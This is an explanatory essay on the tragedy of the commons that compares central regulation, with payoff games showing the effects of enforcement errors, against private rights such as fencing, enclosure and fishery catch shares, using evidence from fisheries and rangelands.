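Ostrom warned against using models as metaphors when making policy. A metaphor draws attention to one or two similarities. Many people share a real pasture, as they do in Hardin's story, so the story helps a reader see what may go wrong. The mistake is to assume that the real pasture also has the story's other features, such as herders who never talk and rules that nobody can alter. Economists hold these features fixed so that they can solve the model, but nobody has checked whether they are fixed on that pasture.

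Writers have applied the tragedy of the commons to famine in the Sahel, acid rain, urban crime, conflict in Cyprus, overspending by the US Congress and the organisation of the Mormon Church. In 1980 Romeo LeBlanc, Canada's fisheries minister, told a meeting of fishermen that unrestrained self-interest at sea meant "you end up destroying your neighbour and yourself". Ostrom objected that this was not true of Canadian fisheries in general. *The Economist* argued in 1988 that fishermen left to themselves would overexploit fish stocks, so managers needed "effective hegemony" over them.

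Ostrom objects to applying the model without checking whether a place fits it. She does not object to simplification itself, since all models leave things out and she built several herding games of her own. An official could check the fit by asking whether the users can exclude strangers, whether they meet, whether they can see what the others take, and whether the law lets them change their rules. LeBlanc's description might well have fitted some Canadian fisheries and not others.

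Outsiders can easily skip the check because rules that users make themselves are hard for them to see. If no government agency enforces a limit, Ostrom wrote, some analysts presume that nobody does. A visiting forester who finds no warden and no written regulations may conclude that a village wood is open to all, even though the villagers have limited its use for generations. The governments of Thailand, Niger, India and Nepal took over forests that villages had been regulating, and Ostrom argued that this turned them into open access. Some of the new state agencies issued elaborate rules but had too few foresters to enforce them, and paid them so little that many lived on bribes.

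### How far the essay shaped policy

Eighteen academic articles cited Hardin's essay within a year, the *Washington Post* printed a shorter version in May 1969, and by August 2012 one database listed 4,320 English-language scientific articles that referred to it. The essay's influence on governments is harder to trace, but CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reports that officials and politicians soon cited it too, and that many people saw it as a scientific justification for state control or, more often, for privatisation.

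Locher traces how two political movements used the tragedy of the commons. The Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world economy would run into physical limits, applied it to the oceans and the atmosphere to argue for joint international management. A group of American economists known as the new resource economists used it to argue for private rights in nearly everything, with support from free-market institutes such as Cato, which published Smith's article. Locher finds that these economists knew Hardin had offered two remedies, and that they ruled out state control by collecting examples of failed public management. Such institutes still present the matter as a contest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* is subtitled "Politics vs. Private Property".

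Hardin influenced what advocates in both movements said, but that is not the same as changing a law. Many of the policies now associated with his essay are also older than it is. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957. India's colonial government reserved large areas of forest for the state under an 1878 act, and Thailand founded its Royal Forest Department in 1896. Kenya's colonial government began a large programme of individual land titles for African farmers in 1954. The law that allowed Kenyan herders to hold ranches as groups dates from 1968, but Hardin's essay came out that December, too late to have shaped it.

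The reasoning also predates Hardin. Lloyd preferred private fields to commons in 1833, and Locher, citing Radkau, notes that the devastated common pasture was a stock image among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century agronomists who opposed collective property. Gordon's 1954 article on fisheries offered the choice between exclusive property and control by an outside authority. Locher's search of Hardin's papers suggests that Hardin reached the same choice without having read Gordon's article.

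When a later policy resembles Hardin's essay, the policymakers may have found the idea elsewhere. Botswana's 1975 grazing policy is a good candidate for Hardin's influence. It let owners of large herds lease exclusive ranches on tribal land, and the government defended it by arguing that no individual gained from keeping fewer animals on communal grazing. This is almost exactly Hardin's argument, and the policy came after his essay. But Lloyd and Gordon had made the same argument before him, and the government also had its own reason for the policy, since it wanted to encourage commercial ranching.

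More likely, the essay gave officials a respectable reason for things they already wanted to do. The anthropologist Appell, quoted on Wikipedia, made a similar charge against people who cited Hardin while imposing "their own economic and environmental rationality" on societies they did not fully understand. But the essay did not persuade every government. Nepal began experimenting with restoring village rights in 1976, when the essay was already famous.

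## Control by a central authority

Under central control, a state authority sets the limits on use and enforces them. Ostrom analyzed how this affects the herders' incentives by adding a fine to the two-herder game, in which each herder earns 10 if both hold back and 0 if both overuse the meadow.

Suppose an agency works out how many animals the meadow can feed, allots half to each herder and imposes a fine of 2 units of profit on anyone who exceeds the limit. The fine is larger than the 1 unit a herder gains by overusing, so restraint becomes the dominant strategy and both herders earn 10.

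Since nobody overuses the meadow, the agency collects no fines and has to pay its wardens with money from elsewhere. Ostrom's game leaves out that cost. It also assumes that the agency knows the right limit, catches every overuser and never fines anyone by mistake.

### When the agency makes mistakes

Suppose the agency fines an overuser with probability y and a herder who has kept to the limit with probability x. On average, overusing then costs 2y in fines and holding back costs 2x. Overusing still brings 1 extra unit of profit whatever the neighbour does, so restraint is the better choice only if

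2y − 2x > 1, or y − x > 1/2.

With a fine of F, the condition is y − x > 1/F.

| One herder's average payoff | Both hold back | Overuses alone | Holds back alone | Both overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No regulator** | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| **Fine of 2, no mistakes** | 10 | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| **Fine of 2, right 70% of the time** | 9.4 | 9.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| **Fine of 10, right 70% of the time** | 7 | 4 | −4 | −7 |

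If the agency judges overusers and innocent herders equally well, a fine of 2 works only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Ostrom's example is an agency that is right 70% of the time. Each herder then does better by overusing, whether the neighbour holds back (9.6 against 9.4) or not (−1.4 against −1.6). Both end up with −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they would get with no agency at all, because they overgraze as before and pay fines as well. (Some printings of Ostrom's book give this result as −1.6. The corrected text of its first chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, has −1.4, which is what the payoffs imply.)

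Breen and Tavoni's *Guards and Vigilantes* finds a similar trap in an evolutionary model in which users pay a tax to hire guards. Guards can keep everybody within the limits under a wider range of conditions than users who punish one another can. But they can also lock in a state where everybody overuses the resource and is punished too lightly to change their behaviour.

Something like this may have happened on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. By 1989, according to Ostrom, catches of cod, flounder and haddock there had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level. Members of Congress wanted new laws, although the government enforced the existing ones only erratically. The fishermen's representatives said the grounds would be in better shape without the government's sporadic attempts to regulate them. In Ostrom's game, both sides could have a point, since enforcement is better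 than none if it is reliable but can be worse if it is not.

The two kinds of mistake count equally in the condition, but wrongful fines also lower the payoff of herders who hold back. With a fine of 2, an agency that never fines an innocent herder needs to catch only a little over half of the overusers to deter overuse. An agency that catches every overuser can wrongly fine almost half of the innocent herders and still deter overuse. Herders who hold back keep 10 under the first agency and, on average, about 9 under the second.

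### The price of a larger fine

An agency that cannot improve its accuracy can raise the fine. With a fine of 10, y − x has to exceed only 0.1, so an agency that judges both groups equally well needs to be right just over 55% of the time. At that accuracy, though, a herder who obeys the rule pays the fine in about 45 seasons out of 100, an average of 4.5 a season, which is nearly half of what restraint earns.

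| How often the agency is right | Smallest fine that deters | Average fines paid by a herder who holds back | What the herder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 1.25 | 0.13 | 9.87 |
| **75%** | 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| **70%** | 2.5 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| **55%** | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| **52%** | 25 | 12 | −2 |

The fine has to be slightly larger than the figure in the second column. An agency that is only slightly better than chance at identifying who overgrazes can still stop the practice, but the fines leave the herders poorer than the overgrazing did. If it cannot tell overgrazers from other herders at all, no fine changes their choices.

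In Ostrom's game, overuse looks easy to deter because a herder gains only 1 unit from it. On the example pasture with eight herders, one who breaks a limit of 4.5 animals can earn about $103 instead of $40.50. An agency that is right 70% of the time would need a fine of about $155 to prevent this. A herder who always obeyed would be wrongly fined three seasons in ten, at an average of $46.50 a season, which is more than they earn from the pasture. Unless the agency returned the money, it would need to be right about 78% of the time for the herders to be better off than with no limit, when they earn $16 each. In practice a warden would find it easier to spot 20 animals than one too many, so the real figure may be lower for flagrant cheating and higher for petty cheating.

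### Taxes, licences and total quotas

With a tax on each animal, the agency only has to count animals, so it doesn't have to tell the guilty from the innocent. When the example pasture holds its best herd of 36, one more animal reduces the value of the other families' cattle by about $7.88. If the tax equals that amount, each family bears the full cost of its animals and stops at 4.5 animals.

This tax alone would leave each family with about $5 a season, less than the $16 it made on the overgrazed pasture, while the agency collected $283.50. The families gain only if the agency returns the money, about $35 to each, as a fixed sum that does not depend on herd size.

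A licence limits who may use the resource but leaves each holder free to decide how much to take. Even if the agency licensed only two of the eight families, they would keep 48 animals between them. A total quota directly limits how much is taken, and fisheries agencies usually rely on one by setting a maximum catch for the year. A total quota alone sets off the race between boats that Hardin complained of, so some governments divide it into shares that fishermen can sell, which introduces private rights.

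A tax and a quota also go wrong in different ways when conditions change. Suppose a drought doubles the damage, so that each animal on the example pasture lowers the value of every other by 50 cents instead of 25. The best herd falls from 36 to 18. With the old tax still in place, the families cut back to exactly 18, because each animal is worth less to them. The old quota of 36 has no effect, because the families would choose to keep only 32 animals anyway. Together they then earn $64, instead of the $162 that a herd of 18 would bring.

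If the grass is normal but the maximum price of an animal drops from $23 to $14, the best herd is again 18. The old tax is so high that the families keep only 4 animals, while the old quota again lets them keep 32. Either way, the pasture yields $32 out of a possible $81, counting the tax revenue. So an agency that uses a tax has to follow prices, which are easy to look up, while one that uses a quota has to follow the state of the grass or the fish, which is much harder.

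All these calculations leave out the cost of running the scheme. Ostrom notes that the economists Dasgupta and Heal, who compared quotas, licences and taxes in 1979, repeatedly warned that these costs may decide which scheme is best, or whether any is worth having.

### Who watches the wardens

Ostrom pointed out that the herders use the same meadow every year and can see both the grass and one another's animals. An agency has to pay people to find out what the herders already know, and then make sure those people do their job. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe.

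A warden's interests may differ a great deal from the agency's. In the two-herder game, overusing the meadow is worth 1 unit to a herder, so he would gladly pay the warden half a unit to ignore it. The herder and the warden both gain, and the neighbour loses 11. A larger fine doesn't solve this, because the herder is bribing the warden to avoid it. It also gives a dishonest warden more power over honest herders, because a herder who has broken no rule may pay several units to avoid a false accusation that would cost him 10.

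The agency could hire inspectors to check on the wardens, but the inspectors would face the same temptations. Stillman, whom Ostrom cites, pointed out in 1975 that people who call for a strong ruler usually assume the ruler will be wise, unselfish and well informed about ecology, and that the users are none of these things. Officials sometimes have better reasons than users to protect a resource, such as a salary that does not depend on this year's catch, but it takes evidence to show whether they act on those reasons.

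### Fish stocks under strong and weak management

The theoretical case for central control is strongest for ocean fisheries. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) reports that fisheries scientists want one set of rules for a species' whole range, because protecting it in one zone makes little sense to them if the fish then swim into another where people may catch them. These ranges can be large. American lobsters live along the coast from Newfoundland to the Carolinas, and swordfish migrate between the Caribbean and Iceland.

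Where governments have managed fisheries intensively, many stocks have recovered. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, compiled trends for the stocks whose size scientists have estimated, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed targets. In regions with less developed management, boats took fish at three times the rate and stocks were half as abundant. *Fish populations around the world are improving*, from Sustainable Fisheries UW, summarizes their prescription as scientific assessment followed by regulation and enforcement.

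Canary rockfish off the west coast of the United States recovered under this kind of management. Tillamook County Pioneer's *Rigorous management practices have led to successful rebuilding* describes how the regional council banned fishing at certain depths and with certain gear, and kept adjusting the rules to hold down the catch. By 2015 the stock had recovered, decades ahead of the original target, and was about as large as in the 1960s. The forecast was off by decades, but the council did not need a perfect one because it kept revising its rules.

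The average across all assessed stocks is less certain. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, objected that stocks vary enormously and that the reported recovery depends on the averaging method. If one stock is at 200% of its target and another is at 40%, the ordinary average is 120%, which sounds like a success. The geometric average, which gives more weight to the depleted stock, is 89%. A fishing town that depends on the second stock needs to know the level of that stock, which neither average shows.

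FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, counts overfished stocks instead of averaging stock size, and the share it finds overfished is rising. It classes a stock as overfished if it is too small to produce its largest sustainable catch. This test is biological, so a stock can pass it even when too many boats are fishing it and wasting the profit. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research institute, reports that FAO's 2025 review covered 2,570 stocks, up from about 450 before, and found 35.5% of them overfished in 2021. FAO's 2026 report puts the share at 37.6%, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The stocks that are not overfished supply 72.6% of the landings from all assessed stocks, so larger fisheries tend to be in better condition than small ones.

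The total catch does not show the problem, because fleets can keep it steady for a long time by moving from depleted stocks to others. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) reports that the world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s, and attributes this to ecological limits and to effective management of some stocks.

The optimistic and pessimistic figures are compatible because they cover different stocks. Hilborn and colleagues covered only stocks that scientists have assessed, which leaves out most of those in South and Southeast Asia. FAO's figures also vary widely by region. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries, gives the share of stocks fished sustainably as 89.3% in the northeast Pacific, 47.1% in the eastern central Atlantic and 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

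The United States has recently reduced overfishing by its own measure. Cooke (2026), in *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*, reports that the federal fisheries agency found overfishing in 15 of the 522 stocks and groups of stocks it tracks, down from 23 in the previous report. The list includes only stocks that are being caught too fast now, so a stock depleted years ago can come off it while still small.

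These comparisons don't prove that management works, because countries with strong management differ from others in many ways. They are mostly rich, their fishermen can find other work, and their agencies may choose to assess the most valuable stocks first. Changes over time are better evidence. Ye and Link (2023), in *A composite fishing index to support the monitoring and sustainable management*, found that fishing intensity in developed countries peaked in 1997 and then fell, a decline they attribute to management, while in developing countries it rose throughout 1950–2017. The timing fits that explanation, although a rich country can also fish less at home by importing more. Together with individual cases such as the rockfish, the evidence supports the claim that a capable agency can rebuild a stock, but it doesn't show that most governments have such an agency.

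### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

Canada lost one of the world's great fisheries, the cod east of Newfoundland and Labrador, even though it had a capable agency. In 1977 it extended its control to 200 nautical miles from shore, which let it keep foreign trawlers off most of the cod grounds and ended open access there. The federal fisheries department employed scientists to estimate the stock, and it set a total quota every year.

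For much of the 1980s the scientists overestimated the number of cod. They relied partly on the trawlers' hourly catch, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense schools and the crews had become good at finding them. Inshore fishermen, who were catching less, said something was wrong. By 1989 the scientists had cut their estimates and advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government allowed 235,000. It closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The closure was supposed to last two years but, apart from small inshore catches, it lasted until 2024.

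Some scientists thought that unusually cold water had also killed cod, but the quotas would have been too high in any case. If officials believe that a stock is twice its real size and set the quota at a fifth of their estimate, boats can take two-fifths of the real stock without breaking any rule. If the quota then stays the same as the stock shrinks, the share they take grows every year, so even a perfectly enforced quota can destroy the stock. Ostrom's games with mistaken fines do not cover this case, because in them the agency always knows how many animals the meadow can feed.

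### State control of water and pasture

Other governments besides Nepal's took over forests that villages had managed and, in practice, left them open to all. Ostrom reports similar results where governments took over inshore fisheries from the fishermen who had run them.

Irrigation allows a more direct comparison, because state and farmer systems operate side by side. Ostrom describes Wai Fung Lam's 1998 study of more than 100 systems in Nepal. Farmers had built some from mud, rock, timber and sticks, while national agencies ran others with modern concrete and iron headworks. The farmers' systems gave higher yields and allowed more crops a year on the same land. Governments may have built on more difficult sites, which would account for part of the gap, but their better equipment should have given them an advantage.

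In a 1998 article in *Science*, the anthropologist David Sneath compared pastures in Mongolia, southern Siberia and northern China, where the grasslands are similar enough to form something close to a natural experiment. Russia and China had put their herders into collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided much of its pasture among households. In Mongolia, herders kept moving their animals long distances between seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the pasture was degraded in the Russian area and more than a third in the Chinese area, compared with about a tenth in Mongolia.

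These figures are strong evidence against settling herders on dry grassland, whoever orders it, but weaker evidence against state control itself, although people often cite them for that. Mongolia also had state-backed collectives until the early 1990s. They organised the seasonal moves and helped with transport, whereas the Russian and Chinese collectives kept herds closer to the settlements. Sneath found that the distance animals moved was a better guide to the damage than their number per hectare. The estimates of degradation also came largely from local reports, and officials in the three countries may not have meant the same thing by "degradation".

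### Why some agencies succeed

Canada's cod managers and the American rockfish managers both had scientists, legal authority and the power to keep foreign boats out. The Americans kept reducing the catch until the stock recovered, while the Canadian government allowed nearly twice what its scientists advised. American law also gives officials less room to exceed scientific advice. Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016) note in *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* that the law sets both the goals for rebuilding a depleted stock and the process for reaching them. In Canada the minister had wide discretion, and every tonne taken off the quota meant fewer jobs that year in places with little other work.

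Mora, Myers and colleagues (2009) found in *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* that management fell short of accepted standards in most of the world. They considered turning scientific advice into policy, through an open process that includes the people affected, a promising way to improve it. The cod fishery suggests why both the advice and the open process matter. Following the scientists' advice in 1989 would have spared many fish, but by then the advice had been wrong for years, and the inshore fishermen had noticed before the scientists did.

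In the nationalised forests and inshore fisheries, the trouble began with agencies that could neither watch the users nor pay honest wardens. Such an agency is in the same position as Ostrom's regulator with 70% accuracy, or a worse one. It may also have done harm, because a weak outside rule can displace the restraint that users had shown without it. On the grasslands of Russia and China, the state was strong enough to enforce its policy, but the policy was wrong for the land.

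Strong management may also cost more than a resource is worth. *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States* notes that management is most effective where agencies measure stocks most completely. Surveys, laboratories and patrol boats are expensive, and much of the expense is the same for a small stock as for a large one. A country that fishes one huge stock of pollock can pay for them out of a tiny part of the catch, but a country with hundreds of small stocks and thousands of canoes landing fish on open beaches might spend more on counting and guarding the fish than the fishermen earn from them.

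## Division into private rights

Counting and guarding a small fish stock can cost a government more than the fish are worth. Private ownership is meant to avoid much of that expense, because owners have their own reasons to count and guard. A family that owned the whole example pasture would bear all the damage from overgrazing, so it would keep its herd at the best size, 36, and no official would have to set a limit or fine anyone.

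If the eight families divided the pasture into eight fenced plots, each would have the same reason to limit its herd. The animals on a plot would share an eighth of the grass, so each one would lower the value of every other animal there by $2 instead of 25 cents. The family would bear all of that loss because it owns every animal on the plot, so it would keep 4.5 animals and earn $40.50. The eight plots together would carry 36 animals and yield the full $324, minus the cost of the fences.

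*Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* points out that two herders who formed a single body to decide the total herd size would also take all the damage into account. With private plots, nobody has to meet or check that the others keep to the decision.

### When ownership is worth its cost

The American economist Harold Demsetz published much of this argument a year and a half before Hardin's essay, according to Essential Scholars (2023). In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) asked why some societies own land privately and others do not. He argued that private rights develop when making people bear the costs of their own actions is worth more than it costs to set up and defend the rights.

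His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's study of the Montagnais, hunters around Quebec now known as the Innu. Jesuits who spent time with them in the 1630s and 1640s described nothing like private land. People hunted mainly for food, so one hunter's kill had little effect on the others. The fur trade then made beaver valuable, and hunting increased sharply. By the early eighteenth century, groups around Quebec were marking off tracts about two leagues square for their own use, and by the middle of the century the boundaries were fairly stable. Some families divided their territory into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a reserve in the centre for emergencies.

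Such rights did not develop on the south-western plains, where the animals had little commercial value and wandered over great distances, so territories would have been hard to defend and not worth much. On the north-west coast, where ships came to buy furs and the animals stayed in the forest, families owned and inherited hunting lands.

The pattern fits the theory well, but it does not show how a society moves from common to private rights. Private rights may benefit a group as a whole while some members lose by them, and those members may block the change. A powerful few may also impose rights that harm everyone else more than they benefit the few. Demsetz mostly left out this transition and asked the reader to imagine a community handing out titles at random.

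He also defined communal ownership as a system in which nobody may interfere with a member's use of the land. That is closer to open access than to an English village commons with stints. He granted that the members might agree to hold back, but thought that bargaining and policing would be expensive, especially when anyone who refused could keep working the land as fast as he liked. He had no measurements of these costs and said it was not obvious how large they were.

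Private ownership does not remove every conflict, since an owner who dams a stream may still leave his neighbour short of water. Demsetz thought such conflicts would be easier to settle on private land than on communal land because fewer people have to agree. If a farmer on communal land pays an engineer not to build a dam, another engineer can build it instead, whereas on private land the farmer needs a deal with only one neighbour. But soot from a factory falls on thousands of homeowners, and bargaining may cost them more than clean air is worth.

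Fencing is also worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a fence as long as one side of the square example pasture costs $20 a season. Eight plots in two rows of four need four such lengths inside the pasture, which cost $80 and recover the $196 that the families lose by overgrazing. A hundred plots need 18 lengths, which cost $360 and recover only $311. The larger group loses more to overgrazing, but fencing would leave it worse off. Demsetz expected owners in this position to buy one another out until the plots were large enough to be worth fencing. On this pasture, most of the hundred families would have to leave.

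Cheaper fences should therefore make private land more common and more productive, and the spread of barbed wire across the American Plains between 1880 and 1900 provides a test. Barbed wire saved farmers the most where there was little wood for fencing. The economist Richard Hornbeck found in 2010 that settlement, land values and the productivity of vulnerable crops rose most in the counties with the least woodland. Many of these farmers already had legal title to their land but had lacked an affordable way to keep other people's cattle off it.

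### An owner's view of the future

An elderly owner who looks after his soil will not live to see most of the benefit, but he can sell the land for more. Demsetz thought this an important advantage of private ownership, because the sale price gives the owner a reason to consider people who are not yet born. A member of a commons who persuades the others to use it more slowly cannot gain in this way, because he has no share to sell.

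However, buyers pay less for a harvest the further in the future it is. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner can make the most money by exterminating a species, if the interest rate is far enough above the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply and the last of them are worth more than it costs to catch them. Suppose a company owns whales worth $1 million that increase by at most 3% a year. Keeping them brings in no more than $30,000 a year. If the company sells them all and earns 5% on the money, it gets $50,000 a year.

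This example is not a tragedy of the commons, because the whalers are not competing to catch the whales first. A group of owners who decided together and wanted the same return would make the same choice. People who want the species to survive for other reasons need a law to protect it or a buyer who shares those reasons.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, write that an owner could in theory profit from driving an extremely slow-growing species to extinction, but that this is rare in practice. They cite a 2007 study by Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, who found that under reasonable assumptions extinction does not pay even when growth is slow, and that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch. This makes sense for most fish, which get more expensive to catch as they become scarce, but it is less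 reassuring for animals that are easy to find and very valuable.

An owner who may lose the resource has less reason to wait to harvest it. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a new government will take the whales, the company values next year's whales about as much as it would if the interest rate were ten percentage points higher.

### Two fenced herds and one wet half

Ostrom objected that dividing a meadow works as planned only if the grass grows evenly. Suppose each half of a meadow feeds 10 animals in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and that each year rain falls on only one half. The whole meadow can then always feed 12 animals, so two herders who share it can keep 6 each and move them to wherever the grass is.

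If they put a fence down the middle, the herder on the wet side has feed for 10 animals but owns only 6. The herder on the dry side also owns 6 but has feed for only 2, so 4 go hungry. Next year it may be the other way round.

| | Animals kept | Animals fed | Feed left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared meadow** | 12 | 12 | None |
| **Fenced, 6 animals each** | 12 | 8 | Enough for 4 |
| **Fenced, 2 animals each** | 4 | 4 | Enough for 8 |
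| **Fenced, with sale of spare feed** | 12 | 12 | None |

Herders who want to be safe every year without trading can keep only 2 animals each, a third of what the meadow supports. Trade solves the problem if the herder with spare grass sells it or rents out the grazing. Insurance can also spread the loss. Ostrom accepted both remedies but pointed out that herders who shared the meadow would not have to pay to set them up. With only one buyer and one seller, bargaining may also take so long that the cattle starve.

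Sharing also takes effort, because the herders have to agree on 6 animals each and count them. Fencing is therefore better when rain falls evenly and neighbours are hard to watch, while sharing is better when rain is patchy and the herders can easily see each other's herds. A single owner of the whole meadow could also move the herd to the wet side, so fencing's problem with patchy rain comes from the size of the plots rather than from private ownership.

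The Montagnais kept some insurance against hunger when they divided up their beaver. According to an account that Demsetz quotes, a starving hunter could kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

Fences have had similar results on real rangeland. In the early 1880s, ranchers in the Texas Panhandle built a fence to stop northern cattle from drifting onto their grass in winter. When blizzards came, cattle that would have walked south piled up against the wire, and thousands died. In Kenya, Maasai families have divided many of their group ranches into individual plots. A 2005 computer simulation by the ecologist Randall Boone and colleagues suggested that dividing one of these ranches into one-square-kilometre plots would reduce the livestock it could feed by about a quarter, while a ranch with more uniform vegetation would lose little. Some Maasai families have since agreed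 to let their herds move across each other's plots again.

Sneath's comparison of Mongolia with its neighbours points the same way, since the grass was in the worst condition where herds moved least.

Botswana tried large ranches, which should have had fewer problems with patchy rain. But many of the people who leased ranches under the 1975 policy also kept their right to graze on communal land. They could use up the common grass first and save their own, so a policy meant to reduce grazing on the commons could increase it. The fault was more in how rights were divided than in fencing, and the government could have avoided it by requiring leaseholders to give up their communal grazing rights.

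Owners of small private plots can also harm each other. During the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, soil blew from one farm on the American Plains to the next. The economists Zeynep Hansen and Gary Libecap found in 2004 that small farms planted more of their land and did less to stop erosion than large ones. Although the land was private, a farmer with a small field was in much the same position as Hardin's herdsman, because he lost the crop from any strip he left unplanted while much of the benefit went to farms downwind.

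### Who receives the rent

Even when private ownership raises total output, the people who used the commons may end up poorer. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this in 1974. In a simple example, a village has 100 workers who can either herd on the common or work for wages elsewhere. A herder on the common earns $25 a day, less 20 cents for every herder there. The wage elsewhere is $20 a day, less 10 cents for every worker there.

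If anyone may use the common, workers join it until it pays no more than a job elsewhere. That leaves 50 people on the common and 50 in other jobs, all earning $15. A private owner hires another herder only if that herder adds at least as much to the value of total output as the wage, and so stops at 30. The other 20 look for work elsewhere, which pushes the wage down to $13 for everybody.

| Per day | Free access | Private owner |
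|---|---|---|
| **Herders on the common** | 50 | 30 |
| **Wage of each worker** | $15 | $13 |
| **Income of all 100 workers** | $1,500 | $1,300 |
| **Income of the common's owner** | $0 | $180 |
| **Profit of employers elsewhere** | $125 | $245 |
| **Total output** | $1,625 | $1,725 |

Total output rises by $100, and the workers lose $200. The owner and the other employers together gain $300, so they could compensate the workers and still be better off, but nothing requires them to.

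Private ownership can leave users worse off even if wages do not fall. Dasgupta, in the book in which he attacked Hardin's "ruin", warned that users might become impoverished if somebody took over a commons and charged them for access. An owner of the example pasture could charge the eight families a fee per animal equal to the tax that cuts the herd to 36. Like the tax, the fee would leave them poorer than overgrazing did. Unlike a private owner, who would keep the fees, the government could return the tax revenue to the families.

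If the eight families divide the pasture equally, they all gain, as long as the fences are cheap enough. Whether private rights make people poorer therefore depends mostly on who gets them.

In England, Parliament enclosed land parish by parish. It passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering some 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of the country. Typically the owners of most of the land in a parish asked for an act, and commissioners then cancelled the common rights and gave each holder a plot in proportion to the rights lost. People who had gathered fuel or grazed a cow by custom, without a legal right, usually got nothing. Those who got a small plot had to pay to fence it, and many sold. A square one-acre plot needs ten times as much fence per acre as a square hundred-acre plot.

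Historians disagree about how much enclosure raised farm output. Using farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had surveyed around 1770, Robert Allen concluded in 1982 that open and enclosed farms were about equally efficient. Landlords charged more for enclosed land, but he argued that most of the increase came out of farmers' income. In 2022, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that enclosed parishes had significantly higher crop yields by 1830, along with more unequal landholdings. They used a feature of the way Parliament handled bills to separate the effect of enclosure from the kind of parish that sought it.

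These results conflict less than they appear to, and both studies found that landowners did well. Young made his survey early in the main wave of acts, and the higher yields per acre may reflect more labour and manure rather than greater efficiency. Clark's finding that enclosing common fields was seldom profitable before 1750 also suggests that the gains came late.

The effect on labourers is harder to establish. Shaw-Taylor concluded that most of them had already lost access to common land by the late eighteenth century, in which case the acts could not have taken it from them. Small owners and cottagers with rights had more to lose. Because the English commons were mostly governed by rules, enclosure shows how private property compares with a managed commons, not with Hardin's open pasture.

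### Dividing the right to catch fish

Ostrom observed that when a resource moves, as a school of cod does, owners can divide only the right to take from it, for example by allotting fishing places, times or quantities. The fish still in the sea remain a common-pool resource.

Fixed rights also work badly when fish move permanently. The US government divides the summer flounder catch among the states according to landings in the 1980s. The flounder have since shifted north towards Long Island, but North Carolina and Virginia still have larger shares than New York. New York challenged the allocation in court and lost.

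The most common way of dividing a fishery is the catch share, a right to a stated portion of the total permitted catch. A fisherman with a 10% share may land 1,000 lb if the total is 10,000 lb, and 500 lb if scientists find fewer fish and the total drops to 5,000 lb. In many schemes he can sell the share or lease it for a season. Economists call these tradable shares individual transferable quotas.

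Catch shares combine state control with private rights: the state sets and enforces the total catch, and private holders divide it up and trade their shares. Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Shares?*, stress that American law treats a share as a privilege that the government can revoke without compensation. The Adam Smith Institute's *Plenty More Fish in the Sea* argues for permanent, tradeable rights in British waters, but even these would be percentages of an official total.

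A share of the catch gives its holder a reason to support a well-chosen limit but little reason to obey it. Someone with 1% of the catch receives 1% of whatever the fishery earns, so he wants the government to choose the total that earns the most over time. But if he secretly lands an extra tonne, he keeps all the money and bears about a hundredth of the damage, so inspectors still have to enforce the limit. A skipper who leases a share for one season does not even have a stake in next year's total.

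Trade in rights lets the fishermen with the lowest costs do the fishing. On the example pasture with 36 animals, each animal sells for $14. A family that spends $5 on an animal earns $9, and one that spends $8 earns $6. If the second family sells its grazing rights to the first for $7.50 an animal, both are better off. But the sale leaves fewer people grazing cattle, and anyone the second family had hired loses that work.

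### Slower seasons

When a government limits only the total catch, boats race for a share of it before the season closes. In the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut fishery opened two or three times a year for about 24 hours each time. After individual quotas began in 1995, boats could fish for around eight months, and prices rose, according to *Fisheries Problems and Bureaucracy in Aquaculture Anti-Commons View* (2024).

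Halibut was a famous case, so it may not be typical. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched 39 American catch-share fisheries with similar ones that did not adopt catch shares at the same time. In *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, Birkenbach reports that boats with catch shares took about a month longer, on average, to land 80% of the year's catch. The extra time lets crews choose better weather and sell more fresh fish, instead of flooding the market and freezing the rest.

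The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly for cheaper species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones. The team attributes this to fishermen hurrying through the cheaper fish to leave time for the others. In *Slowing the race to fish* (2017), the same three researchers acknowledge that part of the cost saving from catch shares comes from having fewer boats, which may not help a fishing community as a whole.

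### Effects on fish stocks

Costello and colleagues studied 11,135 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had transferable quotas by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below a tenth of the previous record. By 2003, the share of collapsed fisheries was about half as large among those with quotas as among the rest.

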